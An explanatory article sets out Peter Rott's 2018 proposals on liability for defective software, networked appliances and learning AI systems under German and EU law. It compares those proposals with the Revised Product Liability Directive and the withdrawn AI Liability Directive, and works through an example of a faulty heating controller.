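# Peter Rott on product liability and consumer protection for software and AI products

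## Peter Rott's work and the law he set out to change

Peter Rott is a German professor of private law who specialises in consumer protection. He has long worked on product liability, the rules on when the maker of a product must compensate people for injury or damage it causes. The European rules date from 1985, before consumers used apps or networked appliances. In 2018 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) published his expert opinion on the gaps in these rules, *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* (roughly, "The need for reform of liability law, especially for digital applications").

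Rott studied law at Bayreuth, with additional training in economics, and completed his doctorate at Erlangen-Nuremberg in 2002, according to the University of Oldenburg's notice *Peter Rott appointed*. He held posts at Sheffield, Copenhagen and Ghent, a junior professorship at Bremen and a professorship at Kassel, where he wrote the 2018 opinion. He then filled a chair at Oldenburg on an interim basis. The university appointed him to it on 1 November 2022, according to its *Latest news* (2026).

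Much of his work is commissioned. For vzbv he has reported on financial supervision, online legal services and, in April 2026, debt collection. His 2024 report on digital fairness for BEUC, the umbrella group of national consumer associations in Europe, concentrated on questions of proof. He co-wrote a study of personalised pricing for the European Parliament. The University of Oldenburg's *Publications* page also lists the legal part of a European Commission study on product safety and a 2019 volume on certification that he edited. He alone wrote the product liability part of the Dauses/Ludwigs handbook, a standard commentary on EU economic law, in its 2008, 2013 and 2021 versions, according to the university's *Schriftenverzeichnis*. He is one of four editors of the *Handbook of Consumer Law*, published in December 2025. Two doctoral candidates at his chair finished theses in 2024, one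 on liability for self-driving vehicles and one on AI in medicine.

### Strict liability under the 1985 Directive

The law Rott examined begins with Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which Germany implemented through its Product Liability Act. The 1985 Directive still governs products placed on the market up to 9 December 2026, and its successor, the Revised Directive, applies to later ones. The 1985 Directive makes producers strictly liable. A claimant must prove damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two, but not fault. Fault-based liability, by contrast, requires a careless or intentional breach of duty.

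In a German case that Rott cites, a dehumidifier caught fire and experts could no longer establish which part had failed. The regional court in Verden held in 2007 that a product that sets itself and its surroundings on fire is defective even if the failed part can't be identified. Under strict liability, it didn't matter whether the manufacturer's engineers should have known better.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the producer presented the product, what uses the producer had to expect (including foreseeable misuse) and when the product came onto the market. A product that complies with an industrial standard, such as a German DIN norm, can still be defective, because these standards set only a minimum. The word "producer" covers the maker of the finished product, the makers of its components, firms that put their own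 brand on it and importers into the EU. If several of them are liable, the claimant can demand the whole sum from any one. A shop is liable as the producer only if nobody can identify the producer and the shop fails to name the producer or the shop's own supplier within a reasonable time.

Rott regards this open definition of a defect as sound and sees the main problem as proving that a defect exists. Consumer associations had asked for a reversal of the burden of proof while the 1985 Directive was still a draft, but the European legislature refused. Germany's standard of proof, meaning how certain a court must be before it treats a fact as established, made the claimant's task harder. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, requires enough certainty to silence doubt without wholly excluding it, and has said expressly that mere probability is not enough. English courts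 ask only whether a fact is more likely than not. A claimant whose evidence makes a defect sixty per cent likely would therefore prove the defect in England but not in Germany.

Rott briefly gives the usual reasons for holding producers liable without fault. Producers can control the risks of a product better than users can. Strict liability gives them a stronger incentive to avoid danger than fault-based liability does. They can also insure themselves and recover the premiums through their prices, which spreads the cost of accidents over all buyers instead of leaving it with the buyer who is harmed. The last two reasons are in some tension, since a fully insured producer has less to fear from a claim. Rott's discussion of compulsory insurance contains a partial answer, which is that insurers would take account of a firm's preventive measures when they set its premium.

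### Where compensation stopped

The 1985 Directive covered death, personal injury and damage to property, but only if the property was of a kind ordinarily used privately and the claimant mainly used it that way. It did not cover damage to the defective product itself. If faulty control software wrecks a car in a collision, the owner cannot recover the price of the car under these rules, although the other driver can recover for damage to a private vehicle. The Directive also excluded financial loss that did not result from injury or property damage.

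The European legislature set a threshold of 500 euros for property damage to keep small disputes out of court. Most member states, including Germany, treated it as a deduction, so someone who lost 510 euros could claim only 10. Britain and the Netherlands treated it as a minimum and awarded the full amount once the loss exceeded 500 euros. The European Commission accepted that consumers' losses are often below 500 euros.

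Member states could also cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Germany had lobbied for this option to make the risk easier to calculate and insure, and set its cap at 85 million euros. Most member states set no cap. As far as Rott could tell, no case had reached the German figure by 2018, so the cap had had little practical effect. He could imagine large losses, though, if software that controls a power station failed.

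Claimants had three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. In any case, every claim lapsed ten years after the producer put the individual product into circulation, even if the harm had not yet appeared. The ten-year limit is a serious obstacle for people with slow-developing diseases, such as those caused by asbestos, and the European Parliament once favoured twenty years for hidden defects. Rott did not expect the limit to cause difficulties for digital products.

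The most disputed limit is the development risk defence. Producers escaped liability if they could prove that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology when they put the product into circulation. Some German scholars criticise the defence as a retreat from strict liability, while others welcome it because it removes risks that no one could calculate. The Court of Justice of the European Union read it narrowly in 1997, holding producers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the usual practice in their industry. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court in that case, gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that never leaves the region as knowledge that is not accessible. The defence can rarely succeed on this reading, and Rott found that national courts had hardly ever accepted it.

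### Why Germany could not simply add stronger rules

Even if the German government had shared these criticisms, it could not have acted on most of them alone. In three judgments of 25 April 2002, the Court of Justice held that the 1985 Directive is a measure of full harmonisation, so member states may provide neither more nor less protection than it does. France and Greece had left the 500 euro threshold out of their national laws, which benefited consumers, and the court ruled that they had to apply it. France had also allowed producers to rely on two of the defences only if they had monitored their products after sale. The court rejected this condition too, because where the Directive offered a choice, states had to take one of its options and could not invent an intermediate one. Later judgments stopped Denmark from making suppliers strictly liable alongside producers.

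Germany could therefore have repealed its cap, which was optional, but it could not abolish the threshold, extend the ten-year limit or move the burden of proof to the producer. The 1985 Directive left untouched general tort law, contract law and special liability regimes that already existed for particular sectors, such as the German rules on medicines. But the Court of Justice looks at the substance of a national rule, so a rule that makes a producer liable without fault for damage from a defective product falls within the harmonised field even if the legislature places it in a statute on contracts. Rott applied this to the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst's proposal for direct claims by consumers against manufacturers. In his view, such a claim could not, as the law stood, include strict liability for losses under 500 euros.

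Member states could still introduce strict liability for services, which the 1985 Directive did not regulate, and extend product liability to property in commercial use. They could also ease the claimant's task without reversing the burden of proof. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between a vaccine and multiple sclerosis. The Court of Justice nevertheless allowed French judges to infer both defect and causation from circumstantial evidence, such as the short time between injection and illness and the absence of any family history. The evidence had to be serious, clear and consistent, and the producer had to remain free to rebut the inference.

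### The German routes: tort and contract

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay compensation. Because this liability depends on fault, full harmonisation under the 1985 Directive did not block it. It has no 500 euro threshold, protects commercial property, and applies to service providers and, within limits, dealers. It also applies regardless of whether software counts as a "product", a contested point under the Directive.

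Rott explains that German courts have largely removed the need to prove fault, which would otherwise be a serious drawback of section 823(1) despite these advantages. Once a claimant has proved a defect in design or manufacture, the court presumes that the manufacturer breached a duty and was at fault, and manufacturers seldom disprove this. The strict and fault-based regimes are therefore more similar than their names suggest. Claimants under section 823(1) must still prove causation to the same high standard of proof. If any of several manufacturers might have caused the harm and the claimant cannot prove a breach by one of them, none of them has to pay.

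Section 823(1) also adds a duty that the 1985 Directive lacks. Manufacturers must keep monitoring their products after sale, actively look for signs of danger, and warn users or, in some cases, recall the product. In a 1986 case about a Honda motorcycle fitted with another firm's handlebar fairing, the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to foreseeable combinations with other firms' accessories. Rott applies the same reasoning to devices that run third-party software. Under this duty, however, the claimant gets no presumption and must prove that published information or users' experience gave the manufacturer reason to act.

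Contract law is the other route to compensation, but it is narrower for most injured consumers. Bystanders have no contract, and buyers usually have one with a shop, not with the manufacturer. German law also made contractual damages depend on fault, unlike the law of some other member states and the UN rules on international sales. A retailer that sold a sealed device with a hidden software error can often argue convincingly that it was not at fault. The buyer's rights also depend on the type of contract. German courts treat the permanent acquisition of standard software as a sale and its temporary use as a lease, and some lawyers would split the contract for a refrigerator that orders groceries into a sale of the appliance and a service contract for the ordering function.

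Victims of road accidents could get compensation more easily, and this would still be true if the car drove itself. They could claim from the vehicle's keeper and directly from the keeper's insurer, which might then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was defective.

### Product safety law

All these rules concern compensation after harm has occurred. Product safety law is public law that governs which products firms may sell and what authorities may do about dangerous ones, including ordering a recall. In 2018 its general European basis was Directive 2001/95/EC, with separate legislation for groups such as medical devices. A manufacturer can break product safety rules before anyone gets hurt. It can also comply with them and still owe compensation, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than the minimum required for sale.

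German law links product safety law to civil liability through section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which lets people claim damages if they are harmed by the breach of a statute meant to protect them. In a 2017 judgment on breast implants, the Court of Justice held that EU law allows but does not require member states to impose civil liability for breaches of the European rules on medical devices. Rott expected the same reasoning to apply to product safety law in general. The link added little to claims against manufacturers, because courts already treat the European safety requirements as the minimum standard under section 823(1). It did not make proof easier, and with few exceptions it covered only injury to people. If a defective appliance burned out a flat but hurt nobody, the owner would have had to rely on the Product Liability Act, section 823(1) or a contract.

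## The 2018 expert opinion on harm from digital products

Rott's opinion for vzbv is 86 pages long. Its cover is dated 4 May 2018, but his list of writings, the University of Oldenburg's *Schriftenverzeichnis*, dates it to 2017. He wrote it while the European Commission was evaluating the 1985 Directive, including how well its rules suited software, robots and networked appliances. The Commission's report on how member states were applying the Directive, *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament* (2018), reached the Council of the EU on 7 May 2018. Rott's list of writings also includes two related book chapters, *A Consumer Perspective on Algorithms* (2019) and *Produkthaftung im Zeitalter der Digitalisierung* ("Product liability in the age of digitalisation", 2020).

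vzbv commissioned the study, and Rott wrote it expressly from the consumer's point of view. He left out the liability of consumers towards third parties and the claims that manufacturers and their suppliers may have against each other. He also left out proposals to reduce manufacturers' liability in order to encourage innovation. The opinion is therefore a case for stronger protection, and he does not test it against the argument that liability holds back new products.

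He mostly considers physical harms. Faulty code can make a medical device, a car or a household appliance fail and injure someone or damage property. Faulty code can also destroy data, or leave a security gap that lets strangers read a consumer's data and misuse their identity. He cites a 2017 news report about spying through a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Is software a product?

The 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable thing, even one built into another thing or into a building, and included electricity. It did not mention software, so whether someone injured by software could use the strict liability rules depended on how a court read the word "movable".

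Embedded software caused little difficulty. A refrigerator is a product whether a thermostat or a program controls it, and a self-driving car is also a product. The manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including code bought from another firm.

Lawyers disagreed about whether software sold on a data carrier such as a DVD or USB stick counts as a product. Those who excluded it compared it with a book containing bad advice, where the fault lies in the information, which is not tangible, and not in the paper or binding. Rott answers that the comparison does not fit the accidents he is discussing. A reader who eats a poisonous mushroom on a book's advice has decided to follow that advice, whereas defective control software causes damage without any such decision. He adds that product liability already covers some wrong information, because inadequate instructions can make a product defective.

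Rott's main argument is that it makes no difference to a driver whose brakes fail whether a material or a line of code was at fault. If the law covered only the material, the driver would also have to prove which of the two had failed, which would undermine the protection the Directive was meant to give. The example is strongest for software added to a device later. A car maker is liable for the brakes of a finished car either way, but the maker of a separately sold program is liable under these rules only if the program is itself a product. Rott also cites a 1989 answer to a member of the European Parliament in which Lord Cockfield, speaking for the Commission, took the view that the Directive covered software. The Court of Justice had not decided the point.

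Downloaded software was an even harder case because no physical object changes hands. Most German authors treated it as a product, but some did not, and Rott thinks even BEUC probably had doubts. He argues that a download is stored on a notebook or in an appliance, so a physical copy exists afterwards, as with a disc. He adds that the word "movable" serves only to exclude land and buildings, and that its meaning is a matter of European law, so the narrower definition of a "thing" in the German Civil Code does not settle it. Müller's *Software als „Gegenstand“ der Produkthaftung* similarly proposes a definition that follows the Directive's purpose and is independent of the German one.

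Several consequences follow if this is right. Updates are products too, even if an appliance downloads them from a cloud service automatically. So is software written for a single customer, because the European Parliament's proposal to limit the Directive to industrially made goods failed. Giving an update away doesn't exempt a firm from liability, since the exception for non-commercial activity depends on the producer's activity as a whole. The same applies to open-source software from a business that otherwise works for profit. In a "smart home", the rules cover the installed hardware and software but not the building.

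Rott also argued that if software were not a product, Germany could on its own introduce strict liability for it, because the Directive would not regulate software and full harmonisation would not apply. A sentence in the German Product Liability Act stating that software is a product would therefore be lawful whether it clarified what the Directive already meant or extended national law into an area that the Directive had left free. He preferred an amendment to the Directive itself. He wanted the law clarified because consumers tend not to pursue a claim if its legal basis is uncertain.

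### Software that the consumer never receives

Some software stays on a provider's computers, and the consumer only uses it over the internet or feels its effects at home. Most German authors excluded such software from product liability because the consumer never receives a product. Rott accepts that the provider is performing a service but points out that it is also using a product, the software.

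He relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment of the Court of Justice. A Danish hospital was preparing a kidney for transplant and flushed it with a defective fluid it had made, which ruined the kidney. The hospital argued that the fluid was a minor part of a medical service, and the Advocate General agreed that the Directive did not apply. The court nevertheless treated the fluid as a defective product and the hospital as its producer, although the patient had never possessed the fluid. By the same reasoning, the maker of control software is liable if an outside firm uses it to run a consumer's heating and the software fails.

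However, the firm that merely uses the software is not liable under these rules. A consumer whose pipes burst may be unable to prove whether the program was faulty or an employee entered the wrong setting. If the program was faulty, the consumer can claim against the software maker, but a claim against the service firm for an employee's mistake needs another legal basis. Rott therefore wants strict liability for digital services alongside product liability. The consumer could then claim from the service firm in both cases, and the firm could recover the money from the software maker if the program was faulty.

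He proposed to confine this to software for tactical reasons. The Commission had proposed a directive on liability for services in general in 1990 and formally withdrew it in 1994, and he feared that another debate on that scale would block the reform. Others also had difficulty with the boundary between products and services, which he wanted to make inconsequential. Joggerst and Wendt (2021) observe that European law has no uniform definition of a service, which makes the vague phrase "movable thing" even harder to apply.

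### Proving that the software was at fault

Including software in the Directive would achieve little if claimants could not prove that it was defective. Rott first interprets the existing burden of proof in claimants' favour. In *Faber* (2015), a car bought by a consumer had burned out and nobody could find the cause. The Court of Justice held that the buyer only had to show that the car did not conform to the contract, not why. Rott applies the same reasoning to product liability. A claimant must show that the software caused the damage but need not find the bug. If one manufacturer supplied several connected devices, it should be enough to show that one of them must have been at fault.

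This does not help if the devices come from different manufacturers. The claimant then has to show whose product was defective, which is barely possible once a networked system has failed, according to the specialist literature Rott cites. German courts accept typical sequences of events as provisional proof, for example if the same accident has happened to many people, but Rott expects little from this because digital products keep failing in new ways.

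Rott's first choice is to reverse the burden of proof, so that producers would have to prove their software was free of defects. This required a change at European level. He takes the idea from the Commission's proposal for a directive on contracts for digital content, which required suppliers to prove that the content was in order. The original proposal set no time limit on this duty because digital content does not wear out, although the legislature was still debating this point. Rott thinks the same reasoning applies equally to product liability.

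The comparison is weaker than Rott suggests. Software does not wear out, which is a reason to believe that a fault discovered today was there on the day of sale. But the 1985 Directive already required the producer to show that a defect had arisen later. It is harder to establish whether there was any defect at all, and the absence of wear does not help with that. A better argument, which he makes elsewhere in the chapter, is that the producer knows how the system works and the consumer does not. Advocate General Bobek had argued in the *Sanofi Pasteur* vaccine case that national rules of evidence may differ by type of product and may correct such an imbalance.

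If the European legislature did not reverse the burden of proof, Rott wanted Germany to lower the standard of proof for digital products to "more likely than not". He thought Germany was free to do this and that European law even required it. The Court of Justice had said that rules of evidence must not make claims excessively difficult and that the Directive aims at a fair distribution of risk. In his view, German courts would breach European law if they applied their usual standard in all product liability cases.

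Rott wanted the same lower standard for causation and cited German precedents. Under the Infection Protection Act, the state compensates people harmed by a vaccine if a causal link is probable, which the Federal Social Court takes to mean that more supports the link than contradicts it. Lawyers were also discussing a similar rule for medical malpractice. Rott conceded that one would expect events in a computer network to be easier to reconstruct than the course of an illness, but remarked drily that life with IT specialists is not like that.

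The second half of his fallback would require each manufacturer in a networked system to log the data streams from its own part. If a consumer alleged that this part caused the damage, the manufacturer would have to produce the logs, and if it had kept none, it would bear the burden of proof.

German and European courts had already reasoned this way in other fields. Doctors have to document treatment, and in 2014 the Court of Justice held that consumers should not have to prove that a lender had failed to inform them or to check their creditworthiness. In the closest case, from 1996, a contractor had installed a backup program without checking that the transfer had worked, and the customer lost data. The Federal Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the contractor because the check would have preserved the missing evidence. Since 2017, German road traffic law has required highly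 automated cars to record the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, so that investigators can establish who was in control.

The legal scholar Gerald Spindler had objected that mass-market software needs no such rule, since an expert can always examine another copy. Rott replies that some events occur only in the provider's sphere, which the consumer cannot access. This is convincing for networked products, because an expert can learn from a second copy how the program was written, but not which signals the original received at the time of the accident. Rott also considers the duty fair to producers, who can protect their position in court simply by keeping the logs.

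### Several possible wrongdoers

A lower standard of proof does not help in every case. If three firms supplied parts of a smart home and each is equally likely to have caused a fire, the probability for each is one third, and the claim fails against all three even under the English standard. Logs may rule out some of the firms, but only if they show where the fault lay.

Under German law, if several people acted wrongfully and nobody can tell whose act caused the harm, each is liable for the full sum. Legal scholars apply this rule to product liability. It only overcomes doubt about causation. The consumer can claim from either maker if the home system and the control software were both defective, but the rule does not apply if only one of them was defective and nobody knows which.

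Rott considers whether all potential wrongdoers should be jointly liable in that situation and then sort out the cost among themselves. He finds this desirable, but only as a fallback if easier rules of proof turn out not to be enough. Joint liability was incompatible with the 1985 Directive and would break with the accepted principle that a person pays only for harm connected to their own product or conduct. The group of liable parties could also grow without limit, so the legislature would have to define it. He suggests the makers of components designed to work together in a network, or manufacturers together with the service firms they have authorised. This would exclude makers of software that nobody had planned for, so a consumer who had added such software could still end up without a claim.

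The closest existing model is American market share liability, under which makers of an identical product each pay damages in proportion to their sales. It applies only to interchangeable products, which the parts of a smart home are not, so Rott's version would go well beyond it.

### Systems that learn after sale

Under product liability law, a producer is liable only for defects that existed when it put the product on the market. This seems to create a gap for systems that learn, because a machine may pick up dangerous behaviour from its user or from other software months after the sale, possibly in a way that no human can retrace.

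Rott denies that there is a gap. The original programming determines, in outline, what a system can learn, and users are entitled to expect the manufacturer to prevent it from acquiring dangerous characteristics. If it does acquire them, it was defective from the start, because it left the factory able to learn them. Under the existing rule on foreseeable misuse, the manufacturer must also prevent the system from learning from users' common mistakes and from the errors of other firms' devices. Its responsibility ends only if the user does something unforeseeably odd or deliberately misuses the product.

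Rott applies the same approach to hacking and interference. Software must be reasonably secure against viruses and attacks, and a device may be defective if it lets outside software corrupt it. He rejects the argument that consumers cannot complain about software faults because they expect all software to have them. Self-driving cars, in his view, must at least meet the standard of conduct that traffic law sets for human drivers, since they are meant to drive better than people do.

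Producers might still invoke the development risk defence for undiscoverable defects. This is a real possibility with learning systems, and Rott grants that the state of science may make it impossible to foresee how some of them develop. But he denies that the defence lets firms sell immature products whose effects they can't assess. In his view, a system is unsafe if it is marketed without enough knowledge of how it will behave. He mentions estimates that self-driving cars would need several hundred million kilometres of test driving.

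His claim that the old law could cope with learning systems relies heavily on this step, which is open to challenge. If ignorance of future behaviour always counts as a defect that the producer knew about, the defence would hardly ever apply to products that learn. A manufacturer could reply that it had tested the system as thoroughly as science allowed and that the legislature created the defence for exactly this situation. Rott's answer is stronger against a firm that tested too little than against one that did everything possible and was still surprised. The Court of Justice had not settled the matter in 2018.

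Some lawyers responded more radically to machine autonomy by proposing an "electronic person", a legal status that would let an autonomous system owe compensation itself. The idea came from contract law, where lawyers wondered whether a declaration produced by a machine could still count as a human's. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated flight booking system, that the declaration comes from the person or company using the computer. Rott notes that the status could help accident victims when several people or programs had influenced the system, because they could claim from the system without working out which of them was responsible. But somebody would have to supply the system with money to pay. He also insists that the status must never relieve the manufacturer of liability, because the manufacturer would then have less reason to avoid defects. He treats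 the idea as a separate debate from product liability reform.

### Lost data

Rott argued that "thing" should have the same meaning in the 1985 Directive's rules on products and in its rules on damage. If software is a thing when it causes damage, then software and data must also be things when they are damaged. Liability would then cover a virus that wipes a hard disk without damaging the disk itself, as well as the loss of private files stored in a cloud. He asked for an express rule in the Directive and a matching one in section 823(1) of the Civil Code, where most scholars already regarded data as protected. vzbv (2019) still complained in an October fact sheet that it was unclear who is liable for lost data.

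The amount of compensation is a further difficulty. Under German law, the owner can recover the cost of restoring the data if restoration is technically possible. If that cost is disproportionate, the person liable may pay only for the loss in value, which for family photographs could be close to nothing. Rott mentions that courts could avoid this by considering sentimental value when they decide whether the cost is disproportionate, or by awarding damages for non-material harm. Consumers must also expect a deduction if they made no backup. In 2010 a court in Koblenz held the owner two thirds responsible, and some lawyers would refuse compensation altogether.

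### Thresholds, insurance and contracts

Rott wanted to abolish the 500-euro threshold for property damage. Restoring a private person's files will often cost less than that, so protection for data would mean little while the threshold remained. In Germany the threshold did not keep small cases out of court, since claimants could sue for the same sum under section 823(1), and out-of-court dispute resolution had become widely available since 2013. He also wanted to abolish the German cap on liability. Other countries insured the risk without one, and the cap did not protect German firms when their products caused harm abroad, because the courts would usually apply foreign law. His call for a liability period much longer than ten years was aimed more at medicines, chemicals and nanotechnology than at software.

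All these rights are worthless against a bankrupt producer. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women worldwide were affected. The company was clearly liable but became insolvent in 2011. Rott therefore proposed compulsory insurance for all producers, with cover that reflects the type of product and how widely it is sold. He argued that most producers were already insured, so the lack of a duty mainly gave uninsured producers a cost advantage at the expense of consumers and competitors. His example also shows that a national duty may not be enough. France already required such insurance, but the company's insurer paid only patients who lived in France, and French and German courts accepted this.

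Rott's last demand was that sellers and lessors be liable in contract for damages even when they are not at fault. He did not want to extend product liability to the defective appliance itself, because the value of the purchase has always been a matter for contract law. Retailers would pay first, though they are seldom to blame for hidden software errors, and he proposed that they recover the money from their suppliers. The rule would also have to be mandatory, so that traders could not exclude it in the small print or avoid it by choosing another country's law.

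## The European liability reform measured against Rott's proposals

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. The European Parliament and the Council adopted one, the Revised Directive, as *Richtlinie über die Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (2024). The Commission withdrew the other, the proposed AI Liability Directive on fault-based claims, in 2025. Rott's publication lists include no work devoted to either text, so any match between the new law and his 2018 opinion is not evidence that he influenced the law or approves of it.

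He later contributed to two studies for BEUC, which deal with unfair treatment of consumers in digital markets rather than compensation for accidents, though the difficulty of proof is similar. *The Regulatory Gap* (2021) appeared before either proposal. For *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024), he worked on the burden and standard of proof.

Most of Rott's 2018 demands on product liability have at least a partial counterpart in the Revised Directive.

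| Rott's demand in 2018 | Revised Directive |
|---|---|
| Software counts as a product, including downloads | Article 4(1) lists software as a product, and recital 13 makes clear that this includes AI systems |
| Strict liability for digital services | Only for services that a product needs for one of its functions and that its manufacturer controls (Article 4(3) to (5)) |
| Manufacturers must log data and produce the logs | Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence it has (Article 9), but there is no general duty to keep logs |
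| The producer must prove that there was no defect, or at least the standard of proof should fall | The claimant keeps the burden of proof, with rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation (Article 10) |
| Compensation for lost private data | Yes, if nobody uses the data for work (Article 6(1)(c)) |
| No 500-euro threshold | Article 6 contains no threshold |
| No cap on liability | Article 15 forbids national limits on liability |
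| A liability period much longer than ten years | Still ten years, but 25 for injuries that take long to appear (Article 17) |
| Compulsory insurance | No such duty, although states may set up compensation schemes for cases such as insolvency (Article 8(5)) |

Rott's demand that retailers pay contractual damages without fault has no counterpart, because the Revised Directive leaves contract law to the member states.

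### Software, services and data

Software is now a product whether it runs on the consumer's device or in the cloud. This settles the dispute over downloads and remotely operated software in the way Rott had argued for. Information is still not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book or pure source code. Rott had drawn a similar line between control software and a book with bad advice about mushrooms. The distinction will be harder to apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the program is a product but a court might regard its answer as information.

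Digital services come under strict liability only if they are closely tied to a product. Parliament and Council cite live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart refrigerator. They exclude internet access, although a product that becomes unsafe when the connection drops may itself be defective. Rott gives the example of a firm that runs a consumer's heating remotely. The manufacturer of the heating system may now be liable for a faulty service if it provides the service itself or has agreed to another firm providing it. If the consumer hires an independent firm and its employee enters the wrong setting, the consumer must still rely on contract or fault-based liability.

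The rules on data are narrower than the rules on other property. The owner of a laptop can claim for damage to it unless they use it exclusively for work, but they cannot claim for data that they use for work at all. Parliament and Council introduced this limit to prevent too many lawsuits. A freelancer whose laptop burns out could therefore claim for the machine and the family photographs on it, but not for the invoices. There is also no loss to compensate if the owner can restore the files free of charge from a backup. If a security gap lets strangers read private data without destroying it, the consumer has to rely on data protection law.

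Article 7 lists a product's ability to keep learning after sale among the circumstances courts must consider when assessing whether it is defective. This supports Rott's view that a system can be defective because it is able to learn dangerous behaviour. However, Article 11 keeps the development risk defence, so it remains disputed how far that defence protects the makers of learning systems.

### How the presumptions work

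Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. The dehumidifier that caught fire on its own in the Verden case would be an example of such a malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

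Article 10(4) covers cases where nobody outside the company can explain what went wrong. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, in particular because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This comes close to Rott's fallback proposal to lower the standard of proof to "more likely than not". But he wanted that standard for digital products in general, whereas a claimant under Article 10(4) must first convince the court that ordinary proof is excessively difficult. The Revised Directive also does not define "likely", so German courts may expect more than a probability just above fifty per cent.

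The full reversal of the burden of proof that Rott preferred would lead to a different result from the Revised Directive when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that experts put the probability of a software defect at forty per cent and no other presumption applies. Under the reversal, the manufacturer would lose because it could not prove that its software was not defective. Under the Revised Directive, the claimant loses because a defect is not likely. Germany cannot introduce the reversal itself because the Revised Directive, like its predecessor, is a full harmonisation measure.

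Claimants seeking disclosure under Article 9 must present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court may then order the defendant to produce relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. Disclosure can also work against consumers, because a defendant can ask for evidence it needs to answer the claim.

Rott's logging proposal was stricter, because a manufacturer without logs would have borne the burden of proof. Under Article 9, a manufacturer that kept no logs has none to disclose, and their absence does not by itself create a presumption against it. A court could still consider the missing logs when deciding whether proof is excessively difficult. The system would be weak if it rewarded firms for keeping poor records, so much depends on how courts use this discretion.

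### Who is liable when an AI component fails

A household appliance may contain an AI system from another company. The German government's bill to implement the Revised Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), makes both companies liable if a defect in the AI system makes the appliance defective, provided the appliance manufacturer installed the system or agreed to its installation. The consumer can demand the full amount from either company. The AI supplier can avoid liability by showing that the appliance's design or the appliance manufacturer's instructions to the supplier caused the defect.

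An appliance manufacturer does not agree to the use of a third-party app merely by providing an interface, recommending certain brands or not forbidding the app. If a consumer adds such an app and a defect in it causes damage, the app's maker is liable. The appliance manufacturer is liable only if the appliance was itself defective, for instance because it failed to withstand foreseeable interference from other products.

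Volunteers who write free open-source software outside any business are not liable. If a manufacturer builds their code into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects. Software also counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the provider uses the data only to improve security or compatibility. Another company can become a manufacturer if it substantially changes a product without the original manufacturer's agreement and then supplies it. A firm that retrained a heating controller for a purpose the original manufacturer had not assessed might fall under this rule if the change created a new danger or increased the risk.

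If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, consumers can claim from the importer or from a representative that the manufacturer has appointed in writing. If there is neither in the EU, they can claim from a fulfilment service provider, a company that performs at least two tasks such as storing, packing, addressing and shipping the goods. If none of these can be found, a supplier is liable if it does not name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the consumer's request. The same rule can apply to online marketplaces.

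The Revised Directive does not help in the smart home case, where three firms are equally likely to have caused a fire, because a probability of one third is hardly "likely". Firms are jointly liable only if each is liable in its own right. The bill does help if someone else contributed to the damage. For example, if a hacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce the consumer's compensation by blaming the hacker.

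### A worked example

Suppose a learning heating controller wrongly registers a family as away and switches off the heating during a frost. A pipe bursts and causes 900 euros of damage to the family's furniture. The same fault corrupts private files on a computer connected to the controller, and restoring them costs 300 euros.

Under the old German Act, the family can recover 400 euros for the furniture after the 500-euro deduction. It can also claim for the files only if the court regards data as property, in which case the total loss is 1,200 euros and the family receives 700. In either case it must prove the defect and causation to the usual high standard, and it will receive nothing if the court thinks that a boiler from another manufacturer could equally well have failed. A fault-based claim under section 823(1) of the Civil Code could bring the full 1,200 euros, but the family would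 still have to prove causation to the same high standard.

Under Rott's proposals, the family would receive 1,200 euros unless the manufacturer proved that its software was free of defects. The family would still have to show that the controller more likely than not caused the damage.

The family can also recover up to 1,200 euros under the new rules, though the first 900 may be easier to recover. Switching off the heating in a frost under normal settings looks like an obvious malfunction, and burst pipes are a typical result. Corrupted files are not a typical result of a heating fault, so the family may need to obtain disclosure from the manufacturer and rely on Article 10(4) to recover the remaining 300 euros.

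The family can still receive less. If a parent also used the files for work, the family loses the claim for them and receives 900 euros. If there was no backup and the court reduced the data claim by two thirds, as the court in Koblenz did in 2010, the total would be 1,000 euros.

Which rules apply also depends on when the controller came onto the market. The Revised Directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but a correction in the EU's Official Journal, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), changed the date to 8 December, so the new rules cover products first supplied on 9 December. The old Act continues to govern earlier products, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Germany* (2026). If the family's controller came onto the market in November 2026 and fails two years later, the 500-euro deduction still applies.

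### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive proposal

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault, for instance in a claim against a company that used an AI system carelessly. It would not have introduced strict liability or reversed the whole burden of proof.

Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. The EU's AI Act defines which systems are high-risk, and they include some used in recruitment. The claimant would first have had to show that the claim was plausible and take proportionate steps to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

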